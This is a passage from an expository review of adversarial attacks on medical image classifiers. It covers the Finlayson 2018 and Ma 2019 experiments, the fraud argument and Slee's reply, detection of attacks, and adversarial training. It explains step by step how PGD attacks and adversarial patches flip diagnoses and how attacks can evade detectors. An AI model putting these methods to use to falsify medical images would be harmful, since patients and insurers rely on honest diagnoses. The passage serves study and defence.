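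### How wrong labels distort a robustness score

A robustness test compares the classifier's output with the label before and after a perturbation. Wrong labels affect both measurements, and it is tempting to assume that the errors cancel out. They don't, as a simple model shows. Suppose that only a share $\pi$ of the images labelled "pneumonia" really show it, that the others look like healthy lungs, and that the healthy labels are all correct. AUROC compares random pairs of one labelled-positive and one healthy image. With probability $\pi$ the labelled-positive image is truly diseased and the comparison comes out right at the true rate $A$. Otherwise both images are healthy and the comparison is a coin toss. So

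$$A_{\text{measured}} = \pi A + (1-\pi)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}$$

With Oakden-Rayner's permissive figure of $\pi = 0.6$ for pneumonia, a perfect classifier would score only 0.80, and CheXNet's 0.768 is close to that limit. By the same formula, label errors also shrink the measured effect of a perturbation. If blur lowers the true AUROC from 0.95 to 0.75, the measured value falls from 0.77 to 0.65, so a loss of 0.20 appears as 0.12. A classifier tested on bad labels can therefore look more stable than it is, and two classifiers that differ in robustness will look more alike.

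The model is too simple in one respect, since mislabelled images don't always look like healthy ones. If the errors follow a pattern, the network can learn it. CheXNet had an AUROC of 0.937 for emphysema on ChestX-ray14, where perhaps one emphysema label in seven is right. It could hardly have scored so high by recognising diseased lungs, and had presumably learned to find air under the skin (subcutaneous emphysema). If a perturbation hid this air, the network would be counted as failing to detect emphysema of the lungs, even though it had probably never detected much of it.

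The fooling ratio is the share of images whose predicted class changes when they are perturbed, so it does not depend on the dataset's labels. This makes it useful alongside accuracy when the labels are noisy, although it also counts images where the perturbation corrects a wrong prediction.

Cleaner labels for the test images alone would help a good deal. Krause and colleagues improved their retinopathy system in several ways, including a larger input image, and measured the gain against two sets of labels for the same photographs. The AUROC for moderate or worse disease rose from 0.942 to 0.986 against the specialists' consensus, and the gain was smaller against the majority vote. The consensus grades also gave narrower confidence intervals for the effect of image size. The Radiological Society of North America has had radiologists relabel part of ChestX-ray14 for pneumonia, which gives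 chest researchers a similar option for that one finding.

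## The 2018 experiment that chose the three tasks and attacked all of them

Finlayson and colleagues, three researchers at Harvard Medical School and one at MIT, attacked networks they had trained on public images. They posted the first version of their paper online on 15 April 2018. In it, they claim that medical classifiers are easy to fool and that people in medicine stand to gain money by fooling them. Their experiment tests only the first claim. The second is an argument about the American health system, and critics have disputed it more.

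### Why these tasks, and why medicine

The experiment used these three tasks because their images were public and earlier successes on them were highly visible, so the tasks are not a representative sample of medical imaging. Neither reason is related to how easy the classifiers are to attack.

Four days before the paper appeared, the FDA permitted the marketing of IDx-DR, the retinopathy device described above. Finlayson and colleagues saw this as the first time a program could legally diagnose from images without a clinician's input. This made the subject pressing because when no doctor looks at the image, an attacker only has to fool the program and doesn't have to avoid making a doctor suspicious.

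The paper's wider argument starts with the scale of health care spending and fraud. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on health care in 2016, or 17.8% of its GDP, and one estimate put medical fraud at up to $272 billion in 2011. Insurers pay according to codes for each diagnosis and treatment, and often require a particular test as proof. Finlayson and colleagues expected insurers to start requiring an algorithm's confirmation as well. Anyone who could secretly control the algorithm's output would then control payments.

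Besides the shared pretrained networks, they listed other technical reasons why medicine might be an easy target. Specialists often disagree about a diagnosis, so a cheat who alters only borderline images is hard to catch, even if an expert reviews them. Hospital software is also slow to change, so a weakness in a hospital's classifier could last for years. In 2013 most American hospitals still used a disease coding system published in 1978, although its successor had been out since 1990.

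Medical images are also highly standardised in positioning and exposure, which arguably makes them easier to attack. A doctored X-ray has to work only once, as a file, whereas a doctored road sign has to fool a car from many distances and in changing light. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that standardisation may also make it easier to build defences specific to medicine. Both points apply better to X-rays than to the Kaggle retinal photographs, which came from many different cameras.

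According to the abstract, medicine "may be uniquely susceptible" to such attacks. The experiment can't show that, because it has no comparison with ordinary photographs. The researchers also didn't select borderline cases to see whether experts would miss the changes. The experiment is relevant to only one of the listed technical reasons, the shared design of the networks.

### Three replicas of the famous systems

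They built one classifier for each task from a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network pretrained on ImageNet. They trained all three with the same settings, which they did not tune further because the first results were good enough.

For the retina, the researchers merged Kaggle's training and test photographs, grouped the five grades as referable or non-referable, and assigned 88% of patients to training and 12% to testing. For the chest, they took the ChestX-ray14 images labelled "pneumothorax" or "no finding", dropped the "no finding" images of any patient who had both labels at different times, and split the patients 85 to 15. For the skin, they downloaded benign and malignant melanocytic lesions from the ISIC archive and split them 85 to 15, but did not report splitting by patient. If photographs of the same lesion are in both the training and test sets, the skin classifier's score on unaltered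 images is too high.

They trained the chest network on images rotated by up to 45 degrees and mirrored left to right. For the retina and skin networks, they also used full rotations and Mixup, which blends two training images and their labels. They did not train any of the three networks on adversarial examples.

The paper calls the replicas' performance on unaltered images strong but does not compare it with the original systems' performance. The retina replica reached an AUROC of 0.910, about 0.08 below what Gulshan and colleagues reported on their own test sets.

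The chest replica scored 0.937, higher than the 0.889 Rajpurkar and colleagues reported for pneumothorax, but it had the easier task of telling pneumothorax from a clear X-ray. The skin replica scored 0.858, and Esteva and colleagues reported more than 0.91 on different images.

A better classifier would not necessarily have resisted the attacks. Finlayson and colleagues note that, as of March 2018, an ImageNet classifier with a leading defence was only 27.9% accurate under the white-box version of the gradient attack they used. Unlike their medical classifiers, that network was trained to resist the attack.

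### The gradient attack, step by step

An attacker who has the whole model can calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each pixel value, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if that value were raised slightly. The attacker uses it to change the image so that the loss increases, instead of changing the network's parameters to reduce the loss, as training does.

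The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, does this in one step. Finlayson and colleagues used its iterative extension, projected gradient descent (PGD), which works as follows:

1. Start with the original image $x$ and its correct label $y$.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current version of the image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step $\alpha$, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative.
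4. If a value is now more than $\epsilon$ away from its original, set it back to the limit. This is the "projection".
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

In one line, with $\Pi$ for the projection and $x^t$ for the image after $t$ rounds,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

For example, a pixel might start at a brightness of 0.500, with a step of 0.005 and a budget of 0.02. If the gradient stays positive, the pixel goes to 0.505, 0.510, 0.515 and 0.520 in the first four rounds. It then stays at 0.520, because another step would exceed the budget. If the gradient turns negative in a later round, the pixel moves back down. This method has an advantage over a single large step because the attacker recalculates the direction as the image changes.

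Finlayson and colleagues ran 20 rounds with an epsilon of 0.02. They use epsilon for both the step size and the limit, so the step size is unclear. They also don't state the brightness scale. A limit of 0.02 allows a change of about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file if the scale runs from 0 to 1, or about two and a half if it runs from −1 to 1, and either change is hard to see.

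Such small changes can flip a diagnosis because there are so many of them. The usual explanation, which Finlayson and colleagues repeat, is that networks contain many parts that behave like straight-line functions, so the effects of small changes add up. Suppose a colour image has 150,528 pixel values, and that raising or lowering any one of them by a full unit of brightness would shift the network's raw score by only 0.001. If the attacker moves every value by 0.02 in the harmful direction, the score shifts by

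$$150{,}528 \times 0.02 \times 0.001 \approx 3.0$$

The raw score is the logarithm of the odds of disease. A shift of 3 takes the predicted probability from 18% to 82%. If each value moved by 0.02 in a random direction instead, most of the effects would cancel, and the typical shift would be about 0.008, which barely changes the probability. Real networks are not this simple, but the example shows why a classifier can withstand random noise and fail completely under a computed perturbation of the same size.

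### The adversarial patch and its control

PGD requires a new calculation for every image and access to the digital file. Finlayson and colleagues also tested an adversarial patch, a method that Brown and colleagues had published the year before. A patch is a small, conspicuous picture that an attacker pastes over part of the image. Its pixels can take any value, with no epsilon to limit them, but the rest of the image stays unchanged.

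To make one, the attacker starts with an arbitrary patch and pastes it onto a training image at a random place, angle and size. The attacker then calculates how each pixel of the patch affects the probability of the wrong diagnosis, adjusts the patch to raise that probability, and repeats this over the whole training set. In symbols, the attacker looks for

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{X,\,L,\,T}\Big[\log \Pr\big(\hat{y} \mid A(p, X, L, T)\big)\Big]$$

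where $A$ is the image $X$ with the patch $p$ pasted at location $L$ after a rotation and scaling $T$, and $\hat{y}$ is the diagnosis the attacker wants. Because the patch has to work on average over many images and positions, it should also work on images the attacker has never seen. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that someone could build such a patch into the camera itself.

The 2018 experiment used a patch scale of 0.4. If that means 0.4 of the image's width, a square patch covers 16% of the image. A patch that large can hide part of a mole or the edge of a collapsed lung, so the classifier's error may come from missing evidence instead of any special property of the patch.

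As a control, they therefore took the images to which the model gave the highest probability of the target diagnosis, shrank them to the scale of the adversarial patch, and pasted them on at random angles. These natural patches hide as much of the picture and contain real signs of the target diagnosis, but are not optimised. If the adversarial patch does much more damage, the optimisation must be responsible.

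The control pastes a small photograph of a melanoma over a photograph of a benign mole. The resulting image does, in a sense, show a melanoma, so a classifier that labels it "malignant" is not obviously wrong.

### What the attacks did

The black-box attacks used a second ResNet-50, trained separately for the same task, as the surrogate. The table gives accuracy and AUROC on the test images.

| Input | Retina accuracy | Retina AUROC | Chest accuracy | Chest AUROC | Skin accuracy | Skin AUROC |
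|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 0.910 | 94.9% | 0.937 | 87.6% | 0.858 |
| PGD, white-box | 0.00% | 0.000 | 0.00% | 0.000 | 0.00% | 0.000 |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% | 0.002 | 15.1% | 0.014 | 37.9% | 0.071 |
| Natural patch | 78.5% | 0.828 | 92.1% | 0.539 | 67.5% | 0.482 |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0.000 | 0.00% | 0.000 | 0.00% | 0.000 |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 0.000 | 9.7% | 0.004 | 1.37% | 0.000 |

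The white-box gradient attack succeeded on every test image in all three tasks. An AUROC of 0.000 means every diseased image scored below every healthy one. Random noise could not produce this reversal, but the attacker knew the correct labels and pushed the score down on diseased images and up on healthy ones.

Someone committing fraud would usually want only one of these errors. A surgeon who bills for unnecessary operations needs benign moles to look malignant and has no reason to alter the melanoma images. For that threat, the share of benign images that the attack gets classified as malignant is more useful than an AUROC near zero. The white-box result implies that this share was 100%.

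To get an accuracy of 0.00% with patches, the researchers must have used at least two, one for each wrong answer. A single patch that forced the answer "diseased" on every picture would have left the diseased pictures correctly classified.

The classifiers' confidence did not reveal the attacks. Average confidence was 90.4% on unaltered retinal images and 90.9% under the black-box gradient attack, even though nearly every answer under attack was wrong. A clinic that sent low-confidence images to a doctor would have sent few additional images because of the attack.

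The black-box results vary far more. The gradient attack left the skin classifier with 37.9% accuracy but the retina classifier with almost none. The patches transferred better than the gradient attack on the chest and skin, perhaps because a pattern that works across thousands of images and positions depends less on the details of one network. Critics later objected that the surrogates had learned from the same images as their targets. The surrogates also had the same architecture as their targets, so the experiment doesn't show how well an attack would transfer to a different architecture, such as the two that Gulshan's, Esteva's and Rajpurkar's teams had used.

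The retina accuracy of 0.01% may be a misprint, because it doesn't fit the table's AUROC of 0.002. About 19% of the Kaggle photographs show referable disease, so at that accuracy the classifier would have recognised at most about one referable image in 2,000. All the other referable images would have scored below the threshold and, in that best case, all the healthy ones above it, which limits the AUROC to about 0.0005. An accuracy of 1% would fit the table's AUROC and would still be a near-total failure.

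### An accuracy of 92.1% with an AUROC of 0.539

With natural patches, the chest classifier's accuracy fell only slightly, from 94.9% to 92.1%, but its AUROC fell from 0.937 to 0.539, which is barely better than guessing.

Class imbalance explains this. ChestX-ray14 has 60,361 images labelled "no finding" and 5,302 labelled "pneumothorax", so about 8% of the images in a test set drawn from these show a pneumothorax. A program that labelled every image "no finding" would be about 92% accurate, or slightly less after the researchers dropped some of the healthy images.

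Of 1,000 such images, 80 show a pneumothorax and 920 do not. Labeling every image as negative gives 920 correct answers, and the classifier with natural patches had 921. It must have raised one false alarm for each pneumothorax it found beyond the first. Its accuracy would be the same if it found one pneumothorax with no false alarms or 20 with 19 false alarms.

On unaltered images, the classifier was only about three points more accurate than a program that ignores the images. The patches removed nearly all of that advantage, but a three-point drop looks small on a 100-point scale. AUROC compares pairs of diseased and healthy images, so it doesn't depend on how many images are healthy. The patches lowered the classifier's AUROC from 0.437 above chance to 0.039 above chance, removing about nine tenths of its advantage over chance.

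The retina classifier shows the opposite pattern. With natural patches its accuracy was 78.5%, below the roughly 81% that a program would get by labelling every photograph healthy. Its AUROC was still 0.828, because the patches had pushed many scores across the threshold but left most diseased images ranked above most healthy ones. From accuracy alone, we would wrongly conclude that the chest classifier withstood the patches better.

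All three classifiers kept at least 67% accuracy with the natural patches used as a control, but at most 0.3% accuracy with optimised patches of the same scale when the attacker had access to the model. Covering part of the image therefore cannot explain the difference. However, natural patches did reduce the AUROC of the chest and skin classifiers to about 0.5, so those two were fragile even without an optimised attack.

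### The fraud argument

Finlayson and colleagues described how someone might use such attacks in each specialty. American dermatologists earn more if they perform more procedures, and one in Florida received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. An insurer might respond by requiring a classifier to confirm from a photograph that surgery is needed. A dishonest dermatologist could then perturb each photograph, preferably one of a borderline mole, so that the classifier confirmed the need for surgery. A drug company could alter the scans in a clinical trial so that tumours seemed to respond to treatment.

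One objection is that a fraudster could submit a photograph of someone else's melanoma instead of perturbing an image. The paper answers that retinas, chest X-rays and skin are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones and with other patients' images. A perturbed image keeps the patient's distinctive features, so it could still pass that check.

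A year later, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) made the argument in *Science*, in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, with two law scholars among the new co-authors. The article bases its case on how doctors and insurers already behave. It describes "upcoding", which means billing for a more expensive service than the one performed, as rampant. It also gives a milder example, in which the Endocrine Society, a professional body, advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers tend to reject that combination. The society advised them to enter the separate conditions that make up the syndrome instead, such as high blood pressure. Every code in such a claim is true, but the doctor has chosen the codes to get the claim approved.

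They then predict an arms race. If an insurer requires a melanoma classifier's approval before it pays for an operation, fraudsters will first submit photos of other patients' moles. If the insurer then checks identities, they will add invisible perturbations to the photos instead. A dermatologist could also choose the camera angle that gives the desired answer, which falls in a grey area between the two because any angle is allowed.

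The article's evidence of widespread upcoding supports its plausible claim that people will manipulate a payment system, but its case that they will do so with gradient-based attacks is weaker. Such an attack is worth the trouble only if an insurer relies on a classifier's output, the cheat can alter the image before the classifier receives it, and every other kind of fraud is harder. The upcoding suggests that the last condition did not hold in 2019.

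The article proposes storing a hash of each image at the moment of capture. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anybody alters the file. An investigator could compare the stored hash with the hash of the image the classifier received. The article also weighs early regulation against what it calls the procrastination principle, the idea that designers should leave some problems until they arise. It warns that banning vulnerable algorithms until they are robust could do more harm than good, and recommends small steps such as hashing in the meantime.

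### Slee's reply

Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, objected that the article treats doctors as the likely attackers and overlooks why they might manipulate a program. He defines a workaround as an input that someone crafts to make a model correct a mistake, whereas an adversarial example turns a right answer into a wrong one. Researchers can tell the two apart in a laboratory because the dataset has labels, but in a clinic they look the same when nobody knows the true diagnosis, as is often the case with a borderline mole.

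Workarounds are common wherever software makes decisions. Slee cites research by Jennifer Raso, a legal scholar, on welfare caseworkers in Ontario whose employer had replaced their judgement with a scoring program. The caseworkers learned to enter clients' details in ways that produced the decisions they thought right. Slee expects doctors to do the same. He argues that a rule against tampering would stop them, turn them into supervised data-entry clerks, and leave them no way to respond to an insurer whose program denies too many claims.

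His point about one-sidedness is fair for the *Science* article, which mentions that insurers want to pay less but gives no example of an insurer attacking a classifier. In an example from the 2018 paper, an insurer that must cover eye surgery for every confirmed case of retinopathy adds perturbations to mildly positive photographs so that fewer patients qualify. The *Science* article also describes what amounts to a workaround, in which a doctor who is certain that a patient needs an opioid adds phrases to the record to get past an automated refusal.

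Slee's objection to hashing is much less convincing for images than for billing codes and written notes, where choosing the words is part of the doctor's job and there is no original to compare them with. A hash only shows whether the image file changed after capture. A dermatologist who distrusts the first answer can still take a second photograph from another angle, and its hash will match. Hashing would stop her from editing the pixels afterwards, but that is not normally part of patient care.

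The same limit weakens the proposal as a defence. The 2018 paper describes a hypothetical ophthalmologist who sticks an adversarial patch on the camera lens. The patch would already be in the image when it is captured, so the hash would match and the investigator would find no sign of tampering.

Slee also criticises the advice to wait. If hospitals install classifiers before anyone has worked out the cost of policing them, the classifiers will look cheaper relative to doctors than they really are. He would rather start from the interests of everyone involved, including insurers and vendors, and ask how each would respond to a given rule. He exaggerates how far the article recommends waiting, since it also proposes short-term measures, though it does not estimate their cost.

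### Has anyone done it?

In March 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that cutting-edge adversarial attacks "have yet to be found in the health care context". The Berkman Klein Center (2019), a Harvard research centre where two of the co-authors worked, said in its summary of the article that adversarial examples had "yet to make a significant impact in the wild". The second statement is not independent confirmation, since both come from the same group. Both also date from 2019, so they are not evidence about whether anyone has attacked a clinical classifier since.

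The lack of known cases was weak evidence even then. Few insurers or hospitals relied on an image classifier alone, so there was little to gain from attacking one. A successful attack would also have been hard to notice, because the altered image and the classifier's confidence would both look normal. To document a case, an investigator would need to compare the original file with the one the classifier received, which is impossible if the hospital kept only the second.

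## The 2019 study of how small a perturbation suffices and whether it can be detected

Finlayson and colleagues suggested in 2018 that medicine might be unusually easy to attack, but they had tested only medical classifiers. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) reused the three tasks and compared the results with those for classifiers of everyday photographs. They concluded that much smaller perturbations fool the medical classifiers, but that a simple detector can spot the altered images almost every time. The comparison behind the claim about perturbation size is doubtful, and the detection result holds only if the attacker doesn't also try to fool the detector.

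### Four attacks at small budgets

As in the 2018 experiment, the classifiers were pretrained ResNet-50 networks, one for each task. The images were 224 by 224 pixels, with brightness rescaled from −1 to 1. All four attacks were white-box and were designed to produce the opposite of the correct label.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel value once, by the full budget. The basic iterative method (BIM) splits that move into 40 small steps and recalculates the gradient before each. PGD, which Finlayson and colleagues had also used, took 20 steps of a tenth of the budget from a random starting point. The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) took the same steps, but instead of the usual loss it minimised

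$$\max\big(z_y - z_{\text{target}},\; -\kappa\big)$$

where $z_y$ and $z_{\text{target}}$ are the network's raw scores for the correct and the wrong class. The number $\kappa$ sets how far the attack keeps pushing after the wrong class has taken the lead.

Ma and colleagues varied epsilon from 0.2/255 to 5/255 and looked for the smallest value at which nearly every attack succeeded. For the three attacks that take many steps, it was below 1/255 on all three tasks. The first version of the paper gives these accuracies at 1/255:

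| Attack | Retina | Chest | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.03% | 94.89% | 87.62% |
| FGSM | 1.15% | 18.68% | 29.98% |
| BIM | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.21% |
| PGD | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.43% |
| CW | 0.04% | 0.64% | 0.21% |

A researcher who had tried only the one-step attack might have thought the skin classifier partly robust.

### A chest classifier that missed most collapsed lungs

The chest classifier was poor even before the attack. Its AUC was 73.87% in the first version of the paper. In the revised version its accuracy was 93.99% and its AUC only 61.25%.

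The AUCs are probably not ordinary AUROCs. On all three tasks, the first version's accuracies match those of Finlayson and colleagues to the first decimal place, yet its AUCs are 7 to 20 points lower. The likeliest explanation is that Ma and colleagues calculated them from the classifier's yes-or-no answers instead of its scores. An AUC calculated that way is the average of sensitivity and specificity. If $\pi$ is the share of test images that show a pneumothorax, the revised figures mean that

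$$\frac{\text{sens} + \text{spec}}{2} = 0.6125, \qquad \pi\,\text{sens} + (1-\pi)\,\text{spec} = 0.9399$$

The paper doesn't give $\pi$, the share of images that showed a pneumothorax, but specificity cannot exceed 1, so $\pi$ can be at most 7.8%. A program that always answered "no finding" would therefore have been at least 92.2% accurate, and more accurate than the network if $\pi$ was below 6%.

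Whatever the share, the network's sensitivity is between 22% and 29%, so it missed more than 70% of the collapsed lungs. Nearly all the correct answers the attack could change were therefore "no finding" on healthy images. The attack's results are weak evidence about how easily an attack could fool a classifier that detects pneumothorax well.

### Changes smaller than one grey level

Ma and colleagues do not state whether their epsilon refers to a brightness scale from −1 to 1 or to the more common one from 0 to 1. On the scale from −1 to 1, adjacent grey levels in an ordinary image file are 2/255 apart, so an epsilon of 1/255 is half a grey level. The table gives the largest change in grey levels under each reading.

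| Epsilon | Scale from −1 to 1 | Scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3/255 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| 1/255 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5/255 | 2.5 | 5 |

A file can store only whole grey levels. If an attack raises a pixel from 120 to 120.15, saving the image rounds it back to 120. At 0.3/255, rounding would restore every pixel to its original value under either reading. If the change is exactly half a grey level, the result depends on the software's rule for ties. Some programs drop the fraction instead of rounding, so a pixel lowered from 120 to 119.85 is saved as 119, a change of a full grey level.

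This assumes that the pixels had whole values before the attack. Shrinking a photograph can produce fractional values, and a tiny change will then sometimes make a pixel round to the next level, but most of the perturbation would still disappear.

A perturbation this small therefore works mainly if the attacker can alter the numbers after the program loads the image and before the network receives them. Anyone with that much access could probably change the diagnosis directly. The cheating dermatologist in the fraud argument has to submit a file, so he needs changes of at least one grey level. That is unlikely to stop him, because a one-level change is still invisible and well within the range of budgets that Ma and colleagues tried. The measurements at the smallest budgets are useful for comparing networks, but they understate how much an outsider would have to change.

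### Are medical classifiers really more fragile?

Ma and colleagues cite other papers for the claim that targeted attacks on everyday photographs often need perturbations larger than 8/255. At least two of those papers are about training networks to resist attacks, and 8/255 is a customary perturbation budget for testing such networks. Photograph classifiers without such training usually fail at much smaller budgets. Much of the apparent eightfold difference may therefore come from comparing undefended medical networks with defended photograph classifiers.

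The number of classes also matters. The first version of the paper lists it as a reason for the difference, but the revised conclusion mentions only the images and the networks. In a two-class task, any attack that makes the right answer less likely makes the wrong one more likely. An attacker who wants an ImageNet classifier to label a cat as a plane has to make "plane" score higher than 999 other classes. A fairer comparison would use a two-class photograph classifier, such as one that tells cats from dogs, with the same architecture and the same attack.

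Ma and colleagues' first remaining explanation is texture. They drew saliency maps, which mark the pixels where a small change would alter the loss most, and found that the marked areas were larger in some medical images than in everyday ones. They suggest that rich biological texture distracts the network from the lesion, but concede that this is only a partial answer because many everyday photographs are also full of texture. A more serious problem is that the maps show the same gradient that the attacks use, so a large area of steep gradient confirms that the network is easy to attack but doesn't show that texture is the cause.

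They put more weight on the second explanation, that a ResNet-50 is too complex for these tasks. They measured the loss while changing images in two directions, one from the network's own gradient and one from a surrogate's. The loss rose steeply around the medical images and stayed nearly flat around the everyday ones. Again, this result is consistent with the explanation but doesn't test it, because the network was the same size in both cases and only the data differed.

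Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, varied the network instead. They trained ResNets with 8, 20, 32 and 50 layers and a plain five-layer network called CBR-LargeT, each ten times per dataset and from random starting weights. The data were the paediatric pneumonia set, dermoscopic images, and optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina in cross-section and are a different kind of image from retinal photographs. On unaltered images, average accuracy was between 95.0% and 97.5% for every network. Under PGD it was as follows, with epsilon apparently in grey levels:

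| Network | Chest, epsilon 1 | Skin, epsilon 0.1 | OCT, epsilon 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBR-LargeT | 88.4% | 92.6% | 78.4% |
| ResNet-8 | 15.1% | 53.3% | 55.9% |
| ResNet-20 | 7.1% | 38.2% | 35.2% |
| ResNet-32 | 0.4% | 41.8% | 38.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8% | 43.6% | 36.1% |

The five-layer network is by far the most robust. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that simpler networks are more robust, and advise hospitals without security expertise to choose the smallest network that performs adequately. However, they chose the budgets in the table because those gave the widest gap between the best and worst networks. Robustness also doesn't fall steadily with depth among the ResNets. ResNet-8 does best, but on skin and OCT images the 50-layer version is about as robust as the 20-layer one. Results also often differed by ten points or more when the same network was retrained.

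Whether CBR-LargeT is small is also debatable. Its layers have 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, for a total of about 8.5 million parameters, while a standard ResNet-20 has about 0.3 million. Since CBR-LargeT has few layers but many parameters, its success is evidence against deep networks but not against networks with too many parameters.

The melanoma networks that Xu and colleagues compared show a similar pattern. Under a four-step PGD attack at 4/255, accuracy was 36.2% for a 50-layer ResNet, 25.3% for 101 layers and 15.3% for 152. The most robust network was VGG19, at 52.8%. It has only 19 layers, but its standard form has about 140 million parameters, more than twice as many as the 152-layer ResNet. Xu's 50-layer ResNet kept over a third of its accuracy at four times the epsilon that had brought Ma's skin classifier, another ResNet-50, below 1%. Xu's attack took fewer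 steps and the training differed, so the 1/255 figure is better understood as a result for particular networks and attacks than as a property of melanoma images.

These studies suggest that, among networks without special training, deeper ones tend to be easier to attack on medical images, and that choosing a shallower one may reduce accuracy only slightly. It is still unclear whether medical images themselves make classifiers fragile.

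### Detecting the altered images

Ma and colleagues then built detectors to tell attacked images from clean ones. The detectors used the network's internal activations, the numbers its layers calculate on the way to a diagnosis, rather than the pixels. They attacked the test images that the network had classified correctly, trained the detectors on about four fifths of the clean and attacked images, and tested them on the rest.

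The simplest detector feeds the 128 numbers from the layer before the output ("deep features" in the paper) to a random forest, a standard classifier built from many decision trees. A variant first rounds each feature to one of a few values.

Kernel density measures whether an image has close neighbours. For an image $x$ that the network assigns to class $k$, it compares the network's internal numbers $z(x)$ with those of the training images in that class, $X_k$:

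$$\text{KD}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x' \in X_k} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z(x)-z(x')\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

A training image adds almost 1 to the sum if it is nearby and almost nothing if it is distant. (The paper's formula omits the minus sign.) A low density suggests that the image lies in a region of the network's internal space where real images of that class are rare.

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) uses the distances $r_1, \dots, r_n$ from the image to its $n$ nearest neighbours, in order:

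$$\text{LID}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{r_i}{r_n}\right)^{-1}$$

The detector calculates local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) at every layer of the network. LID is high when the nearest neighbours are all about equally far away, which earlier work on photographs had found to be typical of adversarial examples. For example, LID is about 1.7 if four neighbours lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, and about 8.5 if they lie at 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4.

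The table shows how well each detector ranked attacked images above clean ones, as its lowest and highest AUROC over the four attacks.

| Detector | Retina | Chest | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 1.000 | 0.993–1.000 | 1.000 |
| LID | 0.942–0.996 | 0.784–0.969 | 0.648–0.959 |
| Deep features | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.987–0.998 |
| Rounded deep features | 0.989–1.000 | 0.876–0.992 | 0.865–0.955 |

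Ma and colleagues report that detectors of this kind often score below 0.80 against some attacks on everyday photographs. They add in the revised paper that a detector trained on one attack also works well on others. The figures for skin images are less certain than the rest because the detector's test set had only 107 images before the attacks.

Ma and colleagues' explanation is that an attack on a medical image makes the network rely on areas away from the lesion. They used Grad-CAM to map the areas that contributed most to each classification. In a photograph of a cat, the attack moved the focus only from the ear to the face, but in medical images it moved the focus to areas unrelated to the disease. They illustrate this with a handful of images, so it is hard to say how general the effect is.

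Zhou (2020), in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, gives a different reason. Standard attacks keep pushing the network's internal numbers in one fixed direction until they are unlike those of any real image. Ma's results fit this account, since the detectors did worst against FGSM, the weakest of the four attacks. An attack that pushes the network just far enough to change the diagnosis should be harder to detect than one that pushes it to near certainty.

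Zhou also showed that detection becomes much less reliable when the attacker plans for it. Attacks designed to evade detectors got past several leading ones on retinal and chest images. Ma and colleagues had expected that future attacks might fool the classifier and the detector together. An AUROC above 0.98 therefore measures how detectable four existing attacks were, and an attacker who knows about the detector can choose a different one.

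A hospital would face many false alarms even against careless attackers. Suppose a detector flags 98% of attacked images and 2% of clean ones, and one image in 10,000 has been attacked. The detector would flag about 200 clean images for each attacked image it caught.

### What adversarial training gains and costs

Instead of looking for attacks, a developer can train the classifier to withstand them. Adversarial training replaces the training images with attacked versions that keep their correct labels:

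$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\;\max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|\le\epsilon} L(x_i', y_i;\theta)$$

The inner part finds the worst allowed version of each of the $m$ images, and the outer part adjusts the network to classify it correctly. Running this attack on every batch of training images makes training much slower.

Xu and colleagues tried adversarial training on all three tasks and added two methods of their own. Multi-perturbation training randomly varies the perturbation budget and the number of attack steps, since a fixed budget can be too small to help or large enough to hurt accuracy. Misclassification-aware training penalizes the network when an attack changes its output, and does so more heavily for images it already gets wrong. They tested the trained networks with a four-step PGD attack at a budget of 4/255.

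| Accuracy | Melanoma | Retinopathy | Chest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no attack | 87.5% | 89.0% | 86.5% |
| Ordinary training, attack | 0.0% | 0.0% | 45.0% |
| Adversarial training, attack | 80.2% | 25.0% | 81.6% |
| Multi-perturbation training, attack | 82.4% | 31.1% | 83.9% |
| Misclassification-aware training, attack | 82.8% | 34.0% | not applicable |

The melanoma and chest results look like near-complete recoveries, but Xu and colleagues do not report how accurate the retrained networks were on unaltered images. This omission matters most for melanoma. Most of their melanoma percentages fit a test set of 379 images, the size of the 2016 ISIC test set, in which 304 images are benign. Standard adversarial training scored 80.2%, exactly what a program that called every image benign would score on that set, with or without an attack.

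Another of their measurements raises the same suspicion. They applied gradually changing blur, rotation and other ordinary perturbations, and counted how often the network's answer changed from one version of an image to the next. After multi-perturbation training, this rate fell from 9.52% to 0.0% for melanoma and from 12.36% to 0.0% for retinopathy. A network that always gave the same answer would also score 0.0%. The melanoma network's sensitivity on unaltered images would show whether it learned to resist the attack or mostly stopped diagnosing melanoma.

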